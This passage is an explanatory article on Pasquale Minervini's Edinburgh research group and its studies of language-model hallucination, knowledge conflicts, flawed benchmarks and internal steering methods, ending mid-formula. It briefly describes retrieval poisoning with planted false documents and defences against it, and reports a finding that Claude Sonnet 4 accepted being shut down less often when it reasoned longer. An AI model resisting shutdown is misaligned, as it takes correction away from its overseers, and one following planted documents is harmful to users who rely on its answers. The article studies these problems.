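# Pasquale Minervini's research group at Edinburgh and its work on language model reliability

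## The people in the group and the problems they study

Pasquale Minervini is a lecturer in natural language processing at the University of Edinburgh's School of Informatics. Since joining in September 2022, he has worked with doctoral students and outside collaborators on the reliability of large language models, the programs behind chatbots. Much of this work is about why these models state falsehoods and what they do when a document in the prompt contradicts what they learned in training.

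According to the speaker biography on Underline's *Pasquale Minervini* page, Minervini took a doctorate in machine learning at the University of Bari, stayed on as a postdoc in 2015, spent 2016 at the INSIGHT Centre for Data Analytics in Ireland and was a senior research fellow at University College London (UCL) from 2017 to 2022. His interests in those years included knowledge graphs, which store facts as labelled links between named things (Edinburgh, capital of, Scotland), and neuro-symbolic models, which combine neural networks with explicit rules. In 2020 his team won two of the three tracks of a contest in efficient question answering at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. His later work is still about stored facts and how to answer questions from them, but the facts are now stored in language models. A language model has only numerical weights, and a single fact is harder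 to find there than in a knowledge graph, where a person can look up an entry and correct it.

*Homepage of Dr Pasquale Minervini* lists him as a faculty member at Edinburgh and as co-founder and chief technology officer of Miniml.AI, a company that appears as his second affiliation on some of the papers.

### Hallucination and knowledge conflict

A model might be asked "Who was the first person to walk on the moon?" and given a passage in which Neil Armstrong's name has been replaced throughout with another person's, such as Charles Dickens's. If the model answers "Neil Armstrong", the answer is true, but nothing in the passage supports it. The answer "Charles Dickens" would fit the passage but be false.

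Researchers call agreement with the facts of the world *factuality*, and agreement with the supplied document or instruction *faithfulness*. A *hallucination* is a failure of either. *The Hallucinations Leaderboard* (Hong, Gema and colleagues, 2024), a public comparison of models on both counts, uses this distinction. Its example of a factual failure also uses the moon landing: a model answers from memory, with no passage to read, and names Charles Lindbergh. The edited passage is a harder case, because either answer is a hallucination in one of the two senses. A single "hallucination rate" would therefore mean little here, and the leaderboard scores factuality and faithfulness separately.

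*Parametric knowledge* is what a model learned in training and stores in its weights (its parameters), while *contextual knowledge* is what the prompt supplies. A *knowledge conflict* occurs when the two give different answers. In *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024) represent each test case as five items, $(Q, E_M, M, E_C, C)$. In the moon example, $Q$ is the question, $E_M$ the original passage, $M$ the remembered answer (Armstrong), $E_C$ the edited passage and $C$ the answer it supports (Dickens). Conflicts can also arise between two documents in the same prompt, or within a model's own memory, but Zhao and colleagues study only those between memory and context.

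The standard way to produce such cases in bulk comes from outside Edinburgh. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) took existing questions with supporting documents, selected those whose answer is a named entity, such as a person or a place, and replaced that entity in the document with another. NQ-Swap is the dataset made this way from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries, using random entities of the same type as replacements. The source of an answer is then fairly easy to trace, because a model that gives the old name, which is no longer in the passage, is almost certainly drawing on its weights, while one that gives the arbitrary new name has almost certainly copied it from the passage.

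A model can copy an answer from a passage without understanding the passage, though. *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2024) describes an experiment by Chen and others, who altered some passages so that they no longer supported an answer. Models mostly ignored the change in meaning and still gave the likely-looking name. The leaderboard scores NQ-Swap by exact match, the share of answers that match a reference answer, and the reference is the substituted name, so "Neil Armstrong" scores zero. NQ-Swap therefore measures whether a model follows the page, and a high score would be a poor reason to use a model on unreliable pages.

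The group's papers place different emphasis on how often models rely on memory instead of the text they are given. Hong and colleagues treat reliance on memorised training data as a main cause of unfaithful output. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier research in which models mostly followed the context, including one study where most of them gave the remembered answer in fewer than 10% of cases. Their own baseline runs on NQ-Swap fall in between. With no attempt to steer it towards either answer, Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters, gave the name substituted into the passage about 43% of the time and the remembered one about 27%.

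Whether a model *ought* to follow the passage depends on whether the passage is right. Giwon Hong, now one of Minervini's doctoral students, had already studied the case where it is wrong. Hong wrote *Why So Gullible?* (2023) with Jeonghwan Kim, Junmo Kang, Sung-Hyon Myaeng and Joyce Jiyoung Whang, before moving to Edinburgh. It deals with retrieval-augmented models, which fetch documents from a collection and answer with those documents in the prompt. The team planted false documents among the fetched ones and tried three defences:

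- They trained a discriminator, a component that judges which documents someone has altered, inside a question-answering model called FiD that reads many documents at once.
- They instructed GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, to identify the altered documents and disregard them before answering.
- They pasted the discriminator's verdicts into GPT-3.5's prompt, so that GPT-3.5 no longer had to find the false documents itself.

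The third was meant to let each model make up for a weakness in the other, since GPT-3.5 had broad parametric knowledge and the small discriminator was precise at its one task. Here the true answer counts as correct and repeating the false document counts as a failure, which is the reverse of how NQ-Swap is marked.

Macnoise, a dataset of conflicting documents written by a language model, came from the same project, and Zhao and colleagues later used it alongside NQ-Swap. On Macnoise, Llama 3 8B gave the false document's answer about 69% of the time and the answer it had memorized about 19%, a much wider gap than on NQ-Swap. This may be because a document written around a false answer reads more coherently than one with a single name swapped, but the two datasets may also differ in other ways.

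### The researchers

**Aryo Pradipta Gema** began a doctorate at Edinburgh in September 2022, the same month Minervini arrived. Beatrice Alex is his main supervisor, and Minervini and Luke Daines co-supervise. A centre for doctoral training in biomedical AI funds his doctorate. His early focus was medical, and on his personal page he gives his aim as reducing hallucinations to make models more reliable in health care. By January 2026 his University of Edinburgh page, *Aryo Gema* (2026), still listed him as a doctoral student but described wider interests, including AI safety, failures of reasoning and misuse. Gema led MMLU-Redux, a corrected portion of a widely used exam for language models, and DeCoRe, a method for reducing hallucinations as a model generates text. He was also first author of a study of test-time compute, the computation a model spends on reasoning before it answers. His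 most recent work in this line is LOCOS, presented in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026). It is a method for finding the model components that carry information from the prompt into the answer, even when the answer does not repeat the prompt's words.

**Yu Zhao** co-wrote a 2022 paper with Minervini on giving a language model an efficient external memory, while a master's student at the Harbin Institute of Technology in Shenzhen. After some months at Xiaomi's AI laboratory, Zhao started at Edinburgh in September 2023. Zhao (2025), in *YU ZHAO CV 2025 September*, lists Minervini and Mirella Lapata as supervisors and a four-year scholarship from the centre for doctoral training in natural language processing. Zhao led SpARE, which edits a model's internal state to push it towards using either the passage it is given or its memory, and an earlier study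 of how mixing documents in training sequences affects the finished model. In the summer of 2025, Zhao interned at Microsoft Research in Cambridge. As of June 2026, TSG Lab's *Yu Zhao*, a profile at the University of Oxford's Technical Safety & Governance Lab, describes Zhao as a doctoral student at Edinburgh co-advised by Minervini. The Oxford lab also counts Zhao among its own graduate students.

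Minervini is the principal adviser of **Giwon Hong**, and Edoardo Ponti is the second adviser, according to Hong's *cv*. Hong took a master's degree at KAIST, the Korean science and technology university, and worked there on question answering until July 2023, then joined Edinburgh's Institute for Language, Cognition and Computation that September. The School of Informatics funds the doctorate. Hong wrote the first draft of the leaderboard paper and ran its main analyses. Hong has also kept working on false documents, and the bibliography dblp lists a 2025 paper written with Gema, Minervini and others on GRADA, a method that reorders retrieved documents to defend against planted ones. The latest source to confirm that Hong is a doctoral student is the University of Edinburgh's page *Giwon Hong*, from May 2025.

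**Rohit Saxena** was never formally Minervini's student; *Rohit Saxena* lists Frank Keller as adviser and Minervini and Hao Tang as collaborators. Saxena's doctoral research, in the same doctoral training centre as Zhao's, was mostly on long documents and images, and included datasets for summarising film scripts and scientific posters. Saxena worked on hallucination during an internship at Amazon Web Services and for the leaderboard, contributing its summarisation tests. With Gema and Minervini, Saxena also tested whether models that take images can read clocks and calendars. Saxena's own page, with news up to June 2025, lists Saxena as a final-year doctoral student at Edinburgh. The Generative AI Hub, a British research network, also has a profile, *Rohit Saxena*, covering research interests and earlier jobs.

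**Alessio Devoto** was a visiting researcher from Sapienza University of Rome. Devoto's CV, *CV Ale*, lists a doctorate in data science there, begun in November 2022 under Simone Scardapane and still in progress, and a stay at Edinburgh from March to July 2024. Devoto's own research is on running neural networks with less computation and memory. During the visit, Devoto and Zhao developed, as equal first authors, a method for compressing the KV cache, the stored data that lets a model refer back to earlier text without recomputing it. Devoto was then second author on SpARE, and a Sapienza grant funded Devoto's part of the work.

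**Xiaotang Du**, another Edinburgh researcher supported by the language-processing training centre, built the leaderboard's tests of memorised knowledge and worked on SpARE. Du is also first author of a 2026 paper with Hong, Saxena and Minervini on how to word instructions for models that check claims against tables (listed on the ACL Anthology's author page *Giwon Hong*). **Xuanli He**, who works at UCL, Minervini's previous employer, also worked on the leaderboard and SpARE. Xuanli He and Minervini wrote a 2025 paper with Leo Richter and Matt Kusner about a statistical test for detecting when a language model's behaviour has shifted (listed in the ML Anthology under *Minervini, Pasquale*).

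### Funding, computing and the meaning of "group"

The group's funding comes from several sources. Gema, Zhao, Saxena and Du are supported by two centres for doctoral training, through which UK Research and Innovation, the public research funder, supports successive intakes of doctoral students in one field. Minervini's own funding has come from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, the Edinburgh Laboratory for Integrated Artificial Intelligence, an industry grant from the network-equipment maker Cisco and a donation from the consultancy Accenture. Cisco also funded He at UCL, and the chipmaker NVIDIA donated processors. Minervini has advertised two postdoctoral posts, a two-year one funded by the Edinburgh laboratory and a three-year one funded by Huawei through a joint laboratory with the university. Minervini announced on the social-media profile *Pasquale Minervini*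 that a further post, on models that handle images as well as text, has funding from the Generative AI Hub until 2029.

The experiments run mainly on the Edinburgh International Data Facility, the university's shared computing service, and on the School of Informatics' own machines. Hong and colleagues left out closed models such as GPT-4 because of their cost, and the largest model in their published analysis has 13 billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues worked with models of seven to nine billion. Experiments on a model's internal workings require open models anyway, since an outsider cannot inspect or edit the internal state of a model that a company keeps on its own servers. Both sets of results are limited to small open models from 2024 or earlier.

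Minervini refers to "our group" on his homepage, but the author lists show that the term is loose. The leaderboard paper has eleven authors from five institutions, including Peking University and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. SpARE has nine authors, including two from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, and the MMLU-Redux paper has sixteen. Gema, Hong, Zhao, Du, He and Minervini are on all three papers. These six are the closest the group has to a fixed membership, and one of them works in London. The test-time compute study has fourteen authors, but only Gema, Minervini and Alex come from this Edinburgh circle.

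## Tests of what models say, and of the benchmarks themselves

### The Hallucinations Leaderboard

The Hallucinations Leaderboard combines 15 existing tests, which Hong and colleagues ran on 20 open models, the smallest with 125 million parameters. Six of the tests measure factuality. In most of these, a model answers questions from memory, some about obscure subjects, and in two it marks statements as true or false. The other nine measure faithfulness through tasks such as summarising news articles, answering questions about a passage, following instructions and spotting made-up content in an answer. These nine include NQ-Swap, with its substituted names, and SQuAD 2.0, where some questions are not answered by the passage and a faithful model should decline to answer them.

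A model's factuality score is the average of its six results, and its faithfulness score is the average of the other nine. These averages mix different kinds of marks. Guessing earns about 50% on a true-or-false test and almost nothing on an open trivia question, so a faithfulness score of 43 does not mean that 43% of a model's outputs were faithful. The scores are only useful for comparing models given the same tests. The paper also finds that models judge truth and faithfulness better than they produce true and faithful text, but some of that gap may come from the marks that guessing earns on the judging tests.

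Larger models generally scored higher on both factuality and faithfulness, with bigger gains in factuality. Going from 7 to 13 billion parameters raised the factuality score of Meta's Llama 2 by 4.4 points and its faithfulness score by 1.8. Hong and colleagues suggest that larger models store more knowledge in their parameters and so depend less on the context. In the GPT-Neo family, the smallest model followed instructions better than the larger ones, which the researchers attribute to the stronger influence of memorised text in the larger models.

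The paper's most interesting claim is about instruction tuning, which is further training on examples of instructions and good responses. After instruction tuning, Mistral-7B gained 4.6 points of faithfulness and lost 4.7 points of factuality. Hong and colleagues suggest that there may be a trade-off, in which a model that learns to follow its instructions more closely does not become more accurate about the world and may become less so. Their own results for seven tuned models give this only weak support:

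| Tuned model | Base model | Change in faithfulness | Change in factuality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Llama-2-7b | +0.8 | +2.4 |
| Vicuna-7b | Llama-2-7b | −0.8 | +11.3 |
| Llama-2-13b-Chat | Llama-2-13b | +2.6 | +0.1 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Mistral-7B | +4.6 | −4.7 |
| Zephyr-7b | Mistral-7B | −2.5 | −0.3 |
| OpenHermes-2.5 | Mistral-7B | +5.3 | +2.0 |
| Falcon-7b-Instruct | Falcon-7b | +0.8 | −2.8 |

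Only the Mistral and Falcon "Instruct" models gained faithfulness and lost factuality. Three others improved on both scores. One of them, OpenHermes, starts from the same base model as Mistral-7B-Instruct but gained more faithfulness and also improved in factuality. The loss is therefore avoidable and probably depends on what the tuning examples contain.

Some of Mistral's 4.6-point gain in faithfulness may also come just from summaries worded more like the references. Hong and colleagues trace the gain mainly to the instruction-following and summarisation tests, and the leaderboard marks summaries with ROUGE-L, which scores the longest sequence of words that a summary shares with a reference summary, in the same order but with gaps allowed. Suppose the reference is "The council approved the bridge on Monday". The summary "The council rejected the bridge on Monday" shares six of its seven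 words and scores 86%, although it reverses the news. "Councillors voted for the new crossing" is accurate but scores 15%, because the only word it shares is "the". ROUGE-L does not use the original article, so a summary can also lose marks for including true details that the reference leaves out.

A different leaderboard, which Simon Hughes and Minseok Bae started in 2023, uses a trained model to judge whether a summary contains hallucinations. This measures faithfulness more directly, but the scores depend on how often the judge is wrong. The models in Hong and colleagues' analysis date from 2021 to 2023, and their scores are now mainly of historical interest.

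### Wrong answers in MMLU

All these scores assume that the reference answers are right. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, from law to virology, and for years developers quoted it whenever they released a model. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, checked 100 randomly chosen questions from every subject. Fourteen human experts did the work, going back to a question's original source where they could find it. They asked five things in order:

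1. Is the question clear and complete? One econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that appears nowhere in it.
2. Are the options clear? In some chemistry questions, part of the question had become option A and the real option D had disappeared.
3. Is any of the options correct? The right one may have gone missing when someone cut five options to four.
4. Is more than one option correct?
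5. Does the answer key give the correct option?

"Are We Done with MMLU?" found errors in more than 9% of the questions it checked. It estimates a lower rate of 6.49% for MMLU as a whole, presumably because the subjects differ in size and the sample took 100 questions from each. Virology was by far the worst subject, with errors in 57 of its 100 questions. In about a third of the 100, the answer marked correct was wrong. One answer marked correct for preventing Ebola outbreaks was to send the American army to West Africa.

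The experts did not always agree on what counts as an error. For five subjects, Gema and colleagues measured agreement among three annotators with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Kappa was 0.96 for Formal Logic and 0.67 for Virology. The 57% error rate for Virology therefore includes some judgement calls, though a different panel would very likely also have found many errors.

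A wrong key limits how well a good model can score, and it can also put a worse model ahead. Let $w$ be the share of questions with a wrong key, $a$ the share of the other questions that a model gets right, and $m$ the share of wrongly keyed questions on which its answer happens to match the key. Its score is

$$S = a(1-w) + mw.$$

A model that always gives the true answer has $a = 1$ and $m = 0$, so it scores 70% if 30% of the keys are wrong. Suppose a weaker model gets only 90% of the sound questions right, but saw the test questions and keys during training and so reproduces half of the wrong keys. It scores $0.9 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.78$, eight points more than the perfect model. The effect is smaller across all of MMLU, where an error rate of 6.49% lowers a perfect model's score by at most about 6.5 points, and probably by less, since an unclear question can still have the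 right key.

Real models show signs of having memorised some of the wrong answers. In most of the seven subjects with the most errors, models did worse on the flawed questions, as expected. In Professional Law and Formal Logic they did about as well or better, which Gema and colleagues see as possible evidence that the questions were in the training data. The argument is weaker for law than for logic, because many law questions omit that they are about the United States, and a model that assumes American law can reach the keyed answer without having seen the question.

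Gema and colleagues also show that the errors change how models rank. When they dropped the flawed Virology questions, Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, rose from eighth among ten models to a tie for first with three others. The reported rise from 16th place to first somewhat overstates the change, because the 16th place comes from a longer public ranking by HELM, a Stanford evaluation project. Only 43 sound questions remain in the sample, and the scores work out at 40 right answers for the joint leaders (93%) and 37 for the model in last place (86%). The old ranking was unreliable, but a three-question gap is not enough to establish a new one.

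Flawed questions alone cannot explain one change in the same comparison. In Human Sexuality, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 91% on all questions and 43% on the sound ones. Even if GPT-4 had matched the answer key on every flawed question, about 84% of the subject's questions would have to be flawed to produce that drop, a higher share than in Virology, the worst subject. The two scores probably come from runs that differed in some other way, such as how often the model refused to answer.

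The resulting dataset, MMLU-Redux, first covered 3,000 questions from 30 subjects. The later version has 5,700 questions from all 57 subjects, which makes an estimate for the whole exam possible. It labels the flawed questions so that users can drop them, but it does not correct the original answer key. The team also tried using language models to find the errors automatically, and found this difficult.

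Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, puts the best models at or above the human baseline on MMLU. At that level, a few percentage points of error in the answer key can matter as much as the differences between models. The survey also gives rates of invalid questions for nine benchmarks, from 2% for MMLU's mathematics questions to 42% for GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. These rates may be misleading, because the chart's axis is labelled "Precision@50", which normally means the share of the 50 most suspicious questions that turned out to be invalid. If it means that here, the error rate of GSM8K as a whole could be far below 42%.

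### Clocks, calendars and image search

In *Lost in Time*, Saxena, Gema and Minervini (2025) used questions whose answers are hard to dispute. They showed 62 analogue clocks to seven models that accept images and asked for the time. They also asked six questions about each of ten yearly calendars, such as the weekday of New Year's Day or the date of the 153rd day. Google's Gemini 2.0 did best on the clocks, with 14 exactly right (22.58%). OpenAI's o1 got 80% of the calendar questions right but read only three clocks correctly. The three open models were off by about three hours on average, which is what random guessing gives on a 12-hour dial. The general failure is clear, but the order of the models means little because the test is so small that one clock changes a score by 1.6 percentage points.

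Newer models read clocks much better. ClockBench, a larger test by Alek Safar, has 180 clocks and 720 questions. When it came out in September 2025, the best of 11 models read 13.3% of the clocks correctly and people read 89.1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*. By March 2026, the best model, GPT-5.4 High, scored 50.6%, according to Stanford HAI. In September 2026, Illingworth reported 66.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol Max and 90.7% for people in *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs*.

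Sometimes a benchmark has the right answers but does not test the skill it is meant to test. In composed image retrieval, a query consists of a picture and a written change, such as "with shorter sleeves", and the model must find the picture that fits both. In *Do Composed Image Retrieval Benchmarks Require Multimodal Composition?*, Attimonelli, De Bellis and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models the full queries from four benchmarks, then only the text, then only the picture. They counted a query as solvable from one input if any model placed the target in its top ten using the text or the picture alone. The share of such queries ranged from 32.2% in FashionIQ to 83.6% in CIRR. This rule is generous because only one of the 11 models has to succeed, but the strongest single model still solved 64.4% of CIRR queries from one input. Luck explains very little of this, since CIRR has more than 21,000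 pictures to choose from.

Annotators examined 4,741 of the remaining queries and accepted only 1,689, rejecting the others mostly because they were so broad that many pictures would fit. The accepted queries make up a cleaned test called CIRCUS. On the CIRR part, the success rate of one strong model, Qwen3-VL-8B, fell from 70.1% to 24.1%. Part of this drop was inevitable, because the cleaning removed every query that any model could solve the easy way. Attimonelli and colleagues point out that the models have not become worse.

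### When longer reasoning makes answers worse

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and more reasoning usually improves the answer. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks where it makes the answer worse. Gema did this work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and several co-authors work there.

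The team varied the length of reasoning in two ways. In the *controlled* setup, they asked for more or less reasoning, using phrases from "don't think" to "ultrathink" and a maximum number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). They also switched reasoning off in models that had that option. In the *natural* setup, they asked for a step-by-step analysis without specifying its length. They collected five responses to each question, ranked them by length and compared accuracy at each rank.

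The controlled setup is better evidence that long reasoning causes errors, because the researchers choose how much reasoning to request. In the natural setup, a model may write more because it has already gone wrong, and stopping it sooner would not necessarily have made the answer correct.

The simplest task is to count two pieces of fruit. The prompt begins with the statement that the model has an apple and an orange, continues with one to five irrelevant statements containing numbers, such as a probability, and ends with the question of how many fruits there are. The answer is always two. The team wrote 2,500 questions of this kind, some with other pairs of items, and another 2,500 with snippets of Python code as the distractions.

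With little or no reasoning, models were almost perfect on the version with numbers. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% in both setups. DeepSeek R1, an open Chinese model, fell much further, from 70% to 30% with five distractors, but only in the natural setup and not when the researchers controlled the budget. The smaller drop in Opus 4 is therefore stronger evidence that the extra reasoning itself does harm. In their written reasoning, models often considered the simple answer and then went back to the irrelevant numbers.

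OpenAI's o3 was steadier on this task but had trouble with another, in which the questions imitate famous puzzles. One question describes a room of people and the chance that two of them share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are (one). In the controlled setup, o3 did better when the team added more distractions, probably because the distractions made the famous puzzle harder to recognise. This resembles a knowledge conflict, since the prompt contains everything needed for the answer but a memorised solution interferes.

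Two other tasks are less artificial. In one, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives, with no examples to learn from. Study hours were the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 with the real grades. As Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions followed study hours less closely and sleep and stress more closely. Including a few worked examples in the prompt largely corrected this. The other task used logic puzzles with many interlocking clues. Longer responses were less accurate in the natural setup, but results in the controlled setup were mixed.

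On standard arithmetic benchmarks, including GSM8K, accuracy stayed high however long the models reasoned. One of these benchmarks, GSM-IC, adds irrelevant information to school maths problems, so distraction alone is not enough to make accuracy fall with longer reasoning. Gema and colleagues had to design tasks that would produce the decline. Such tasks can prove that a weakness exists, and changing one feature at a time can help to show what triggers it, but they don't measure how often it affects ordinary use, because the researchers chose prompts that were likely to mislead the models. Someone who pastes a long, rambling email into a chatbot may well run into the same problem, but the study gives no estimate of how likely that is.

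The team also gave models 15 sets of questions about behaviour that matters for safety. A typical question in one set is whether the model is okay with being unplugged now that its developers have built a better assistant. With more reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4 accepted being switched off in 47% of its answers, down from 60%. The share for o3 rose slightly, from 72% to 76%, and R1 stayed at about 71% or 72%. Gema and colleagues concentrated on this set because it had a clear pattern, while most of the others showed no trend or only noise. With that many sets and several models, a few trends could appear by chance. A multiple-choice answer is also poor evidence of what a model would do if someone tried to shut it down, and Sonnet 4's longer responses often included doubts about whether its preference was real or simulated. Even so, the drop would not have shown up in a safety test of Sonnet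 4 without extended reasoning.

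## Experiments inside models

Minervini's group has also looked inside open models for the parts that determine whether an answer comes from the passage or from memory, and has used those parts to change the answer.

A language model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to the vector, and this running total is the *residual stream*. In each layer, *attention heads* add information from earlier positions in the text to the stream. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), made up of thousands of small units called neurons, then processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final position's vector into a probability for every possible next token.

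### Steering between the passage and memory

Before trying to steer a model, Zhao and colleagues tested whether the residual stream contains a signal of knowledge conflict. They gave Llama 2 7B and Google's Gemma 2 9B questions from NQ-Swap, some with the original passage and some with the edited one, and recorded the vectors at the last position before the answer. For each layer, they trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that predicts from the vector alone which kind of passage the model was given. The probes' accuracy rose from the first layer to the middle layers, then fell. They conclude that a signal of the conflict builds up by the middle layers, and they analysed it further in a separate 2024 paper.

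A probe may also succeed partly by detecting that an edited passage reads oddly. NQ-Swap inserts a random name, so the passage can seem odd even to someone who doesn't know the answer.

SpARE, the steering method, relies on a *sparse auto-encoder* (SAE). This is a separately trained network that rewrites a vector $h$ as a list of feature activations $z_i$, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the vector approximately as

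$$\hat h = b + \sum_i z_i f_i,$$

where $f_i$ is the fixed direction that belongs to feature $i$ and $b$ is a constant. The hope is that each feature stands for one thing, whereas a single number in $h$ plays a part in many.

Zhao and colleagues first ran the model without steering on conflict cases and split them into those where its answer followed the passage ($C$) and those where it followed memory ($M$). They then averaged each feature's activation within each group.

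They then picked out the features that best predict the choice, using mutual information:

$$I(Z_i;Y) = \sum_{z,y} p(z,y)\,\log\frac{p(z,y)}{p(z)\,p(y)}.$$

Here $Z_i$ is the activation of feature $i$ and $Y$ is the source the model used. The result is zero if the activation carries no information about the source, and grows as it carries more. The method keeps only the top-scoring features, which in Gemma 2 9B were fewer than 0.05% of the SAE activations in six layers. A kept feature that is more active on average in group $C$ gets a target value $z_{C,i}$, its mean in that group. The other kept features get a target $z_{M,i}$ from group $M$. All remaining targets are zero.

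To push the model towards memory, SpARE removes the passage features and adds the memory features:

$$z_i^- = \min(z_i, z_{C,i}), \qquad z_i^+ = \max(z_{M,i} - z_i,\, 0),$$

$$h' = h + \alpha\Big(\sum_i z_i^+ f_i - \sum_i z_i^- f_i\Big).$$

Suppose two features have targets $z_{C,1} = 3$ for the passage and $z_{M,2} = 2$ for memory, and their current activations are $z_1 = 4$ and $z_2 = 0.5$. SpARE subtracts $\min(4, 3) = 3$ from feature 1's activation and adds $2 - 0.5 = 1.5$ to feature 2's. With strength $\alpha = 1$, the new vector is $h' = h - 3f_1 + 1.5f_2$. If feature 1's activation had been only 1, SpARE would have subtracted 1, because there would have been no more to remove. Swapping $C$ and $M$ in the formulas pushes the model towards the passage instead.

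The edit changes the vector $h$ directly, so it keeps whatever the SAE failed to capture. When Zhao and colleagues instead edited the features and rebuilt the whole vector from them, accuracy fell almost to zero. The SAE evidently loses information that the model needs, so its features are useful for editing the vector but don't fully describe it.

They edited layers 13 to 16 of Llama 3 8B and compared SpARE with other ways of steering. The figures are the percentages of answers that matched the intended source:

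| Method | NQ-Swap, towards memory | NQ-Swap, towards passage | Macnoise, towards memory | Macnoise, towards passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 26.6 | 42.7 | 19.0 | 69.4 |
| ActAdd | 37.9 | 51.9 | 26.2 | 73.0 |
| Context-aware decoding | 33.7 | 65.7 | 28.6 | 78.7 |
| Examples in the prompt | 43.7 | 73.4 | 29.5 | 51.8 |
| SpARE | 47.5 | 77.7 | 30.7 | 92.2 |

ActAdd adds a direction to the internal vector without using an SAE. Context-aware decoding compares the model's predictions with and without the passage. SpARE beat both by wide margins on NQ-Swap, but it beat prompting with a few well-chosen examples by only about four points. Prompting with examples needs no access to the model's internals, so it may be good enough on questions like these. On Macnoise, though, examples meant to encourage use of the passage made the model use it less.

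Steering towards memory was harder with every method. This may be partly because a model cannot recall an answer it never learned, which would put the highest possible score well below 100%.

When Zhao and colleagues removed the unwanted features without adding the wanted ones, the model gave neither answer. Adding without removing did worse than no steering. When they applied a fixed edit to every question, without adjusting it to the current activations, the results were close to no steering. They attribute SpARE's advantage over ActAdd to SAE features being cleaner than raw activations, but the fixed edit used the same SAE features, so much of the advantage may come from adjusting the edit to each question.

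The steering results also give some support to the probing result. Steering worked best in the middle layers, where the probes had been most accurate. After an edit towards memory at layer 15, the conflict was harder for the probe to detect, and after an edit towards the passage it was easier.

SpARE needs a sparse autoencoder for the model it is used on, and the experiments cover only short answers to factual questions. Zhao and colleagues don't know whether it would work for long answers or for reasoning in several steps. The user also has to decide whether to trust the passage or the model's memory, because the probe only helps to show that the two disagree.

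### Contrasting a model with a damaged copy

Gema, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *DeCoRe*, tried to reduce hallucinations by comparing a model with a version they had deliberately made worse. Gema did the work while interning at the drug company AstraZeneca.

DeCoRe starts from *retrieval heads*, the attention heads that carry information from the prompt into the answer. It identifies them with a test by Wenhao Wu and others, which hides a short statement (the "needle") in a long text and asks the model about it. A head scores well if it often attends to the token in the needle that the model then writes. DeCoRe sets the output of the top-scoring heads to zero. The model should then still write fluently but make poorer use of the prompt.

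For every new token, DeCoRe combines the predictions of the normal (base) model and the masked one:

$$p(x) \propto \frac{p_{\text{base}}(x)^{1+\alpha}}{p_{\text{masked}}(x)^{\alpha}}.$$

A token's score rises if masking the heads made it less likely, because its probability must have depended on them. If both models make the same prediction, the scores stay the same.

Suppose the base model slightly prefers the remembered answer to the one in the passage. With $\alpha$ fixed at 1, and all other tokens treated as one, the calculation is:

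| Next token | Base | Masked | Base² ÷ masked | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage's answer | 0.45 | 0.10 | 2.025 | 86% |
| Remembered answer | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.313 | 13% |
| Anything else | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.025 | 1% |

The main version of DeCoRe sets $\alpha$ to the entropy of the base model's prediction, $H = -\sum_x p(x)\log p(x)$, which is high when the model is uncertain. In the example, $H$ is about 0.86 and the passage's answer ends up with a probability of 82%. If the base model had given the remembered answer a probability of 0.99 and the passage's answer 0.01, $H$ would be about 0.06 and DeCoRe would change almost nothing. DeCoRe therefore offers little protection against confident mistakes, which may include answering with a well-memorised fact that contradicts the passage.

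On NQ-Swap, DeCoRe raised the score of Llama 3 8B Instruct from 60.6% to 66.1%, well below the 74.2% for context-aware decoding. But context-aware decoding works only if there is a passage to remove, while DeCoRe does not need one. The NQ-Swap scores are not comparable with SpARE's, because Gema and colleagues used an instruction-tuned model and accepted any response that contained the reference answer. On MemoTrap, which tests whether a model will follow an instruction that conflicts with a memorised phrase, DeCoRe raised the score from 65.9% to 74.1%.

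Scores did not improve on every instruction-following test. IFEval uses instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. The 8B model followed every instruction on 68.4% of prompts, down from 70.2%, although the 70B model gained about a percentage point. Gema and colleagues suggest that following such instructions depends less on copying from the prompt.

For news summaries, the score from FactKB, a model trained to rate factual consistency, rose from 47.6 to 66.1, while the ROUGE-L score fell slightly, from 19.9 to 19.5. The FactKB result is more relevant because ROUGE-L is a poor measure of factual accuracy, but its value depends on how accurate FactKB's ratings are.

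DeCoRe did very little for facts recalled from memory. With a fixed $\alpha$, the 8B model gained 0.2 to 0.4 points on three question sets without passages. With $\alpha$ set by entropy, its scores fell slightly on two of the three. This would make sense if the masked heads mainly carry information from the prompt, because masking them would then barely change recall and give DeCoRe little to contrast.

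Masking more retrieval heads helped on MemoTrap and summaries but tended to reduce the gain on NQ-Swap, which fits the theory less well. The best number of heads seems to depend on the task, so DeCoRe is less convenient for open-ended use.

### Finding heads that infer an answer

The test that DeCoRe used to find its heads detects only literal copying. Suppose a long document mentions that Yuki lives beside the Eiffel Tower, and the question is which character lives in France. A head might attend to "Eiffel Tower" and produce output that makes "Yuki" more likely. This helps answer the question, but the test misses it because the token the head attended to is not the token the model wrote.

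*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* therefore scores heads by what they write. For a head that reads from position $j$, the contribution to the correct answer is

$$\phi_j = a_j\,(u \cdot W v_j).$$

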